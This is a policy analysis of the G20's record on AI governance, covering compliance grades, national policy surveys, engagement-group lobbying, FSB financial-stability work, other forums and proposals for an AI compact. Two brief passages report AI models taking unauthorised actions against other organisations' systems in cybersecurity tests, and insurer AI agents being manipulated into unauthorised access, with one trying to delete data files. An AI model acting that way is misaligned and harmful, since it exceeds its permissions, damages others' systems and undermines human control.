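The G20 Research Group does not appear to have published compliance scores for the Johannesburg commitments yet. In a review written just after the summit, it predicted that members would probably deliver little, because few of the commitments required monitoring and the United States had scored only 27% on the Rio commitments (G20 Research Group, 2025).

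*2025 G20 Johannesburg Summit Goals Set and Met* (Kaur and Wu, 2025) gave the summit a C+, or 68%, for its AI goal. Before the summit, the analysts wrote a sentence they hoped the leaders would adopt, about governance frameworks that ensure transparency and fairness. They then graded how closely the declaration matched it, so the grade reflects the declaration's wording and doesn't depend on whether governments implemented anything. The analysts drew such goals from official priorities and earlier commitments, but also from their own judgement of "what the world needs".

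### Inventories of national policies

In 2020, the Saudi presidency surveyed G20 members on what they were doing about the AI principles. It asked each government for up to two policies that supported the principles and up to two that followed the recommendations. Seventeen countries and the European Commission replied. The OECD's *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020) compiles their answers. The OECD took India's entries from its own database and had no information on South Africa.

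The survey accepted policies that "aim at, or have the effect of" supporting the principles. Governments could therefore submit policies they had adopted for other reasons, including some that the G20 could not have caused. The EU published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, before the OECD or the G20 adopted the principles. China issued its own AI governance principles in June 2019, the same month as the Osaka summit, so officials must have done much of the work earlier. Other entries were still plans. Argentina had not begun to carry out its national AI plan, and Brazil was consulting the public on its strategy.

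Governments outside the G20 also published AI strategies. According to *G20.AI* (2022), a study by the Indian think tank ORF, more than 60 countries did so within about five years, starting with Canada in 2017. The G20 includes 19 countries, so at least 40 of those strategies came from elsewhere. Some of these governments belonged to the OECD or had joined its Recommendation, which makes it even harder to separate the G20's influence from the OECD's.

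The inventory is more useful for showing what governments neglected. The OECD found that few policies focused mainly on safety or accountability, while many supported research and development. It suggested that governments pay more attention to the neglected principles and plan in advance how to evaluate their policies. A survey like this could itself influence policy if officials copied one another's ideas. The OECD saw "significant scope" for such learning but did not ask in the survey whether any government had borrowed a policy from another member.

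The effect of UNESCO's work on AI readiness and capacity for Brazil's 2024 presidency is similarly hard to establish. A readiness assessment can record a country's skills, laws and infrastructure at one point and show where it needs help. To credit the G20 with an improvement, researchers would need a second assessment some years later and evidence that officials had acted on the first. UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility may eventually offer better evidence, because researchers can check whether governments follow its advice.

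### Advice from engagement groups

The G20's engagement groups make far more specific proposals than its declarations contain. In 2020, Think20, the group for research institutes, published a proposal for a G20 committee to coordinate AI governance. No presidency has created one. South Africa's 2025 task force came closest, but it was the project of a single presidency.

Business has been more successful in getting its wording adopted. DIGITALEUROPE's *2019 G20 Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy Recommendations* (May 2019) asked governments to support "global, consensus-based, industry-led standards". DIGITALEUROPE is a technology trade association and not part of Business20, the official group for companies, but its request was common in the industry. The annex that ministers adopted three weeks later also recommended global, consensus-based standards, but called them "multi-stakeholder",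 a term that gives a role to unions, researchers and campaigners as well. The G20 finally referred to "voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led standards" in the Carolina Principles of 2026.

The match does not prove that lobbying at the G20 worked. The 2019 phrase came from the OECD, which adopted its text six days after the date on DIGITALEUROPE's paper. Companies had a better opportunity to influence the wording before that, because business representatives sat on the expert group that helped draft the OECD's principles. The host in 2026 was the United States, whose governments have long favoured industry-led standards. That preference explains the change at least as well as seven years of business advice.

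Business20 can also act without waiting for governments. At Johannesburg it announced a $100 million digital inclusion fund for African startups, according to WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund* (2025). If companies pay into the fund, it may help the startups more than a passage in a declaration would, but it is not an example of G20 leaders taking Business20's advice.

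The other groups' positions on AI mostly follow from whom they represent. Labour20, the trade union group, wants workers to have a say when employers introduce AI. It came closest to success in Rio, where leaders welcomed labour ministers' plan for guidelines on trustworthy AI at work, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration*. Civil20, which brings together non-governmental organisations, has pressed for human rights safeguards. Science20, the group of national science academies, made AI one of its five themes in 2024. Youth20 has dealt with AI largely as a question of skills and future jobs, the AI issues on which G20 governments agree most easily.

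Similar wording in an engagement group's proposal and the declaration is especially weak evidence of influence, because organisations in the host country run these groups and often build their programmes around the presidency's priorities. A proposal may resemble the declaration because the group knew what the host wanted. Proposals that the host first opposed and later accepted would be stronger evidence, but finding them would require the negotiating drafts.

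## AI risk in the G20, the G7, the AI summits and the UN

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two dangers dominate the debate about them. One is loss of control, in which a model acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot easily stop. The other is large-scale misuse, such as criminals using a model to break into thousands of computer systems, or a small group using one to design a biological weapon. Early signs of loss of control have appeared. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that advanced models took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute.

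No G20 leaders' declaration has discussed frontier AI as a category or mentioned loss of control. The 2019 annex comes closest on misuse, saying that AI systems should work safely under "foreseeable use or misuse". The leaders' later references to safety and "appropriate human oversight" apply to a faulty loan-screening tool as much as to a model that could help someone make a weapon. In 2024 the OECD revised its own principles to say that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways, but the G20 has kept the 2019 wording.

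Most G20 members have accepted much stronger language elsewhere. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 15 of the G20's 19 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the signatories were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The G20 leaders did not repeat the warning when they met in Rio a year later.

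### AI and financial stability

The G20 has paid closer attention to what AI could do to the financial system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis, brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and has a permanent secretariat in Basel, Switzerland. The FSB cannot pass laws, but many of its members can regulate banks at home.

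The FSB published its first assessment of AI in 2017. It warned that financial firms might come to depend on a few technology suppliers outside regulators' reach, and that nobody might be able to explain some models' decisions. In its next assessment, the FSB (2024) named four vulnerabilities that AI could make worse:

- **Third-party dependencies:** if many banks rent computing or models from the same supplier, a failure there disrupts all of them.
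- **Market correlations:** traders who rely on similar models and data may all sell the same assets at once, which deepens a fall in prices.
- **Cyber risk:** attackers can use AI too, and a bank's own AI systems give them something new to attack.
- **Model risk:** a bank may act on a model's output without being able to tell that it is wrong.

The FSB thought existing financial rules dealt with many of these problems but might need additions. A year later it reported to the G20 on whether authorities could measure them. The authorities were at an "early stage", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The FSB said all four problems were particularly hard to monitor, partly because authorities had little data and companies disclosed little. Supervisors cannot estimate the damage a model's failure would cause, for example, if they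 do not know how many banks use it.

The American presidency then asked for practical guidance. In June, the FSB (2026) published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman, who led the committee behind it, called the final version, which appeared on 15 October, a future "US G20 deliverable". DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the practices, which include making named people responsible for AI, testing systems throughout their use and planning for the failure of an outside supplier. They also call for more human supervision of systems that are riskier or more autonomous. The report illustrates this need with the case of a large life insurer, which found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) into trying to access other systems without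 permission, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

The practices are voluntary. The FSB did not write them for the newest risks from frontier models, though it thought some of the practices would help.

#### Bailey's warning before Asheville

Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, sent G20 finance ministers and central bank governors a letter about those newer risks before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September 2026. His previous two letters had concentrated on other matters, including private credit and the conflict in the Middle East, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

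In its summary of the letter, the FSB (2026) calls cyber risk the "most immediate concern" raised by frontier models. An attacker with a capable model may find software flaws faster than firms can fix them. Many firms use the same few suppliers, so one successful attack could interrupt payments or trading at all of those firms. Martin reports that Bailey asked firms to prepare for such simultaneous failures and to be able to rebuild their systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed. In June the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026).

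Bailey warned that many countries lacked safeguards on how companies develop and release advanced models. His most ambitious request was for governments to close those gaps as a priority. The FSB can advise a bank on recovering from an attack, but it has no authority to make an AI company delay releasing a model. It promised only to look for steps "within its mandate and expertise".

The ministers' response was mild. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*, a summary of their statement, reports that they supported investment in AI, expressed concern about its use in fraud and noted its potential to improve cyber resilience. It mentions no commitment on the release of models. China objected to the statement only on economic subjects, so the ministers' disagreement was apparently not about AI.

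Bailey also warned that investors were borrowing more to buy shares while the prices of AI companies were high, which could make a fall in the market worse. In November, the FSB's members considered the debt that finances AI investment. If AI companies earn less than lenders expect, some may default, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), a Japanese news report. The FSB made AI one of its priorities for 2027.

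### What the other forums do

Outside finance, other forums have asked more of AI developers than the G20 has. None of the instruments below is legally binding.

| Forum | Members | Main instrument | What developers should do | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | AI principles of 2019 | Manage risks and explain decisions, in general terms | No official checks |
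| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | Test for dangerous abilities, protect models from theft and report incidents | Companies' own reports, published by the OECD |
| AI summits | Varies; 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley | Declarations by governments; company pledges made in Seoul | Set limits for severe risks and hold back models that exceed them | Companies' own safety frameworks; an international scientific report |
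| OECD, including GPAI | OECD members and several other countries | OECD Recommendation, revised in 2024 | Follow principles like the G20's, with a way to override or shut down systems | A database of national policies and a monitor of AI incidents |
| UN | 193 countries | Scientific panel and global dialogue, created in 2025 | Nothing specific | Annual scientific report and meetings of governments |

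The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Japan chaired it in 2023 and started the Hiroshima AI Process, four years after bringing the OECD's principles to the G20. The resulting code of conduct is far more specific than those principles. Under the code, developers should examine whether an advanced model could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons, attack computer systems or make copies of itself. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework based on a questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Outsiders can compare their answers, but participation is voluntary and nobody audits the responses.

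AI also takes up more of the G7's attention. In *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, Scott counts 70 commitments on digital technology at the 2025 summit, about two-thirds of them on AI. This count doesn't measure how demanding the commitments were. The G7's main weakness is its membership, because no Chinese developer answers to a G7 government.

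China attended the AI summits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which followed Bletchley, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. No government text in the G20 is as specific. But each host could change a summit's focus. France broadened the Paris summit of February 2025 to jobs, culture and the environment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the "AI Impact Summit" and gave it the theme "welfare for all, happiness for all". Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at this summit.

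The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had a narrower purpose. Canada and France developed the idea within the G7, and 15 members launched it in 2020 to connect governments with researchers working on practical projects. Its secretariat was always at the OECD, whose own AI experts were doing similar work. In July 2024 the members merged GPAI with the OECD's AI programme and kept the GPAI name. India and Brazil take part on equal terms with OECD countries, but China and Russia are not members.

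The UN has the widest membership and the newest institutions. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to review evidence on AI. It also created a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can give governments a common account of the risks, and the G20 has never attempted such an account outside finance. But the panel does not cover military AI, and the United States voted against appointing its members.

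### Whether the G20 should do more

Romero and Patrick (2025), in *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First*, argue that the G20 still matters because no other forum brings together the leaders of the major advanced and emerging economies every year. Its membership is important for frontier AI because it includes both the United States and China, along with India and Russia. An AI company is less likely to accept costly safety tests if its foreign competitors can skip them, so an agreement that leaves out either of the two leading AI powers would be hard to sustain.

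The same membership makes agreement difficult, because any of these governments can block a text. At Johannesburg the other members went ahead without the United States, but doing so is less effective for AI because many of the leading developers are American. The G20 may be more useful once the United States and China have reached some agreement of their own. In 2016, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping formally joined the Paris climate agreement together in Hangzhou, the day before the G20 summit there, and encouraged other countries to follow.

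Supporters of a larger G20 role can also point out that every member has already accepted the 2019 principles and the need for human oversight. Critics can answer that these commitments don't specify when a developer should withhold a model. But FSB experts turned equally general aims, such as accountability and transparency, into practices that bank managers can use, and a technical group could do the same for frontier AI.

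That would require an institution, and the G20 has no staff of its own. But it created the FSB, which Romero and Patrick count among the achievements of its response to the financial crisis. A similar body for AI could collect incident reports, compare national tests and review whether members had kept their promises. Natorski cites a survey of 47 proposals for international AI institutions.

The comparison with finance fails on legal authority. The FSB coordinates central banks and regulators that already had legal powers over banks, but few countries have an authority that can stop the release of an AI model, as Bailey's warning about missing safeguards implies. Government AI safety institutes are the nearest equivalent, but most can only advise. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes an international network through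 which they test frontier models together. An AI board made up of such institutes could share evidence about a dangerous model but could not keep it off the market. Just before Chapel Hill, the United States asked members to avoid new regulatory bodies, which suggests that even this board would meet resistance.

The G20 may also act too late on AI risk. Sidiropoulos (2025), in *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, reports that a review of the G20 carried out under South Africa's presidency found poor follow-through when members were not facing an immediate crisis. The G20 set up the FSB after banks had begun to fail. Waiting for an AI disaster on that scale before acting would be a mistake if the harm could not be undone.

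The agenda also changes with each presidency. According to Romero and Patrick, the United States deleted all earlier documents from the G20's website on the day it took the site over. The G20 normally relies on a "troika" of the past, present and next presidencies to preserve continuity, but Sidiropoulos doubts that this can work when the host excludes its predecessor. Work delegated to bodies such as the FSB has lasted better. The FSB delivered AI reports to the South African and American presidencies in successive years, and it will continue this work under the British one.

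Finally, governments could leave the matter to forums that are better equipped. The World Internet Conference, which is based in China, argues for putting the UN at the centre because AI risks cross borders and countries differ widely in their ability to manage them. Most countries have no seat at the G20. But formal membership does not guarantee participation, and Natorski finds that only a few states are continuously active in the most important international work on AI. Dividing the work among several forums looks more realistic than choosing one. The UN panel can assess evidence, safety institutes can test models, and G20 leaders can give political backing to standards that others have written, as they did with the OECD's in 2019.

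### Proposals for an agreement

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a "global compact" on AI at the Johannesburg summit on 23 November 2025, the day after the leaders had adopted a declaration that did not include one. According to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*, the compact would include human oversight, safety built into the design of systems, transparency, and strict limits on the use of AI in deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Modi also said that systems affecting human life or public trust should be auditable, so that someone can check how they reached a result. He did not explain who would audit them or what would happen to a country that ignored the compact.

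The proposal contradicted American policy. Bhaumik's *G20 Summit* contrasts it with the Trump administration's rejection of "centralised control and global governance" by international bodies. Xi was also promoting a Chinese alternative, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set its own rules.

The United States has been more willing to make arrangements directly with China. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could help if, for example, an AI system from one country attacked a network in the other and officials needed to establish quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel does not limit what either country may build, but it shows that the United States objects to international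 bodies with authority over AI, not to all cooperation on safety.

Leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and little is known about what they will agree on AI. "Pioneering new technologies and innovation" is one of the three themes the United States announced for its presidency, alongside lighter regulation and energy supply. But two unnamed delegates told the South China Morning Post that when the leaders' envoys met in the summer to draft the declaration, the Americans wanted to concentrate on immigration, crime, terrorism, investment and trade (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). Neither delegate mentioned AI. Since then ministers have agreed the texts at Chapel Hill and Asheville, and the FSB has finished its practices for banks. The easiest course for the leaders would be to welcome those documents. A promise to discuss international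 governance of AI, or any mention of frontier models, would be a larger step. A meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami, if it takes place, could matter more for frontier AI than the declaration.

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and has made AI a priority. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced that Britain would use its presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks would be new for the G20's work on AI.

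Burnham's plan overlaps with Modi's on oversight and outside scrutiny, so India is a likely supporter. Britain also has a head start in expertise because it has the AI Security Institute and its central bank governor chairs the FSB. The United States will be harder to persuade, but Britain could make the compact easier to accept by having national institutes do the checks instead of creating a new international body.

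Burnham wants common international principles in place before a dedicated British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). He has taken a risk at home, because British legislation could be delayed if G20 negotiations stall.
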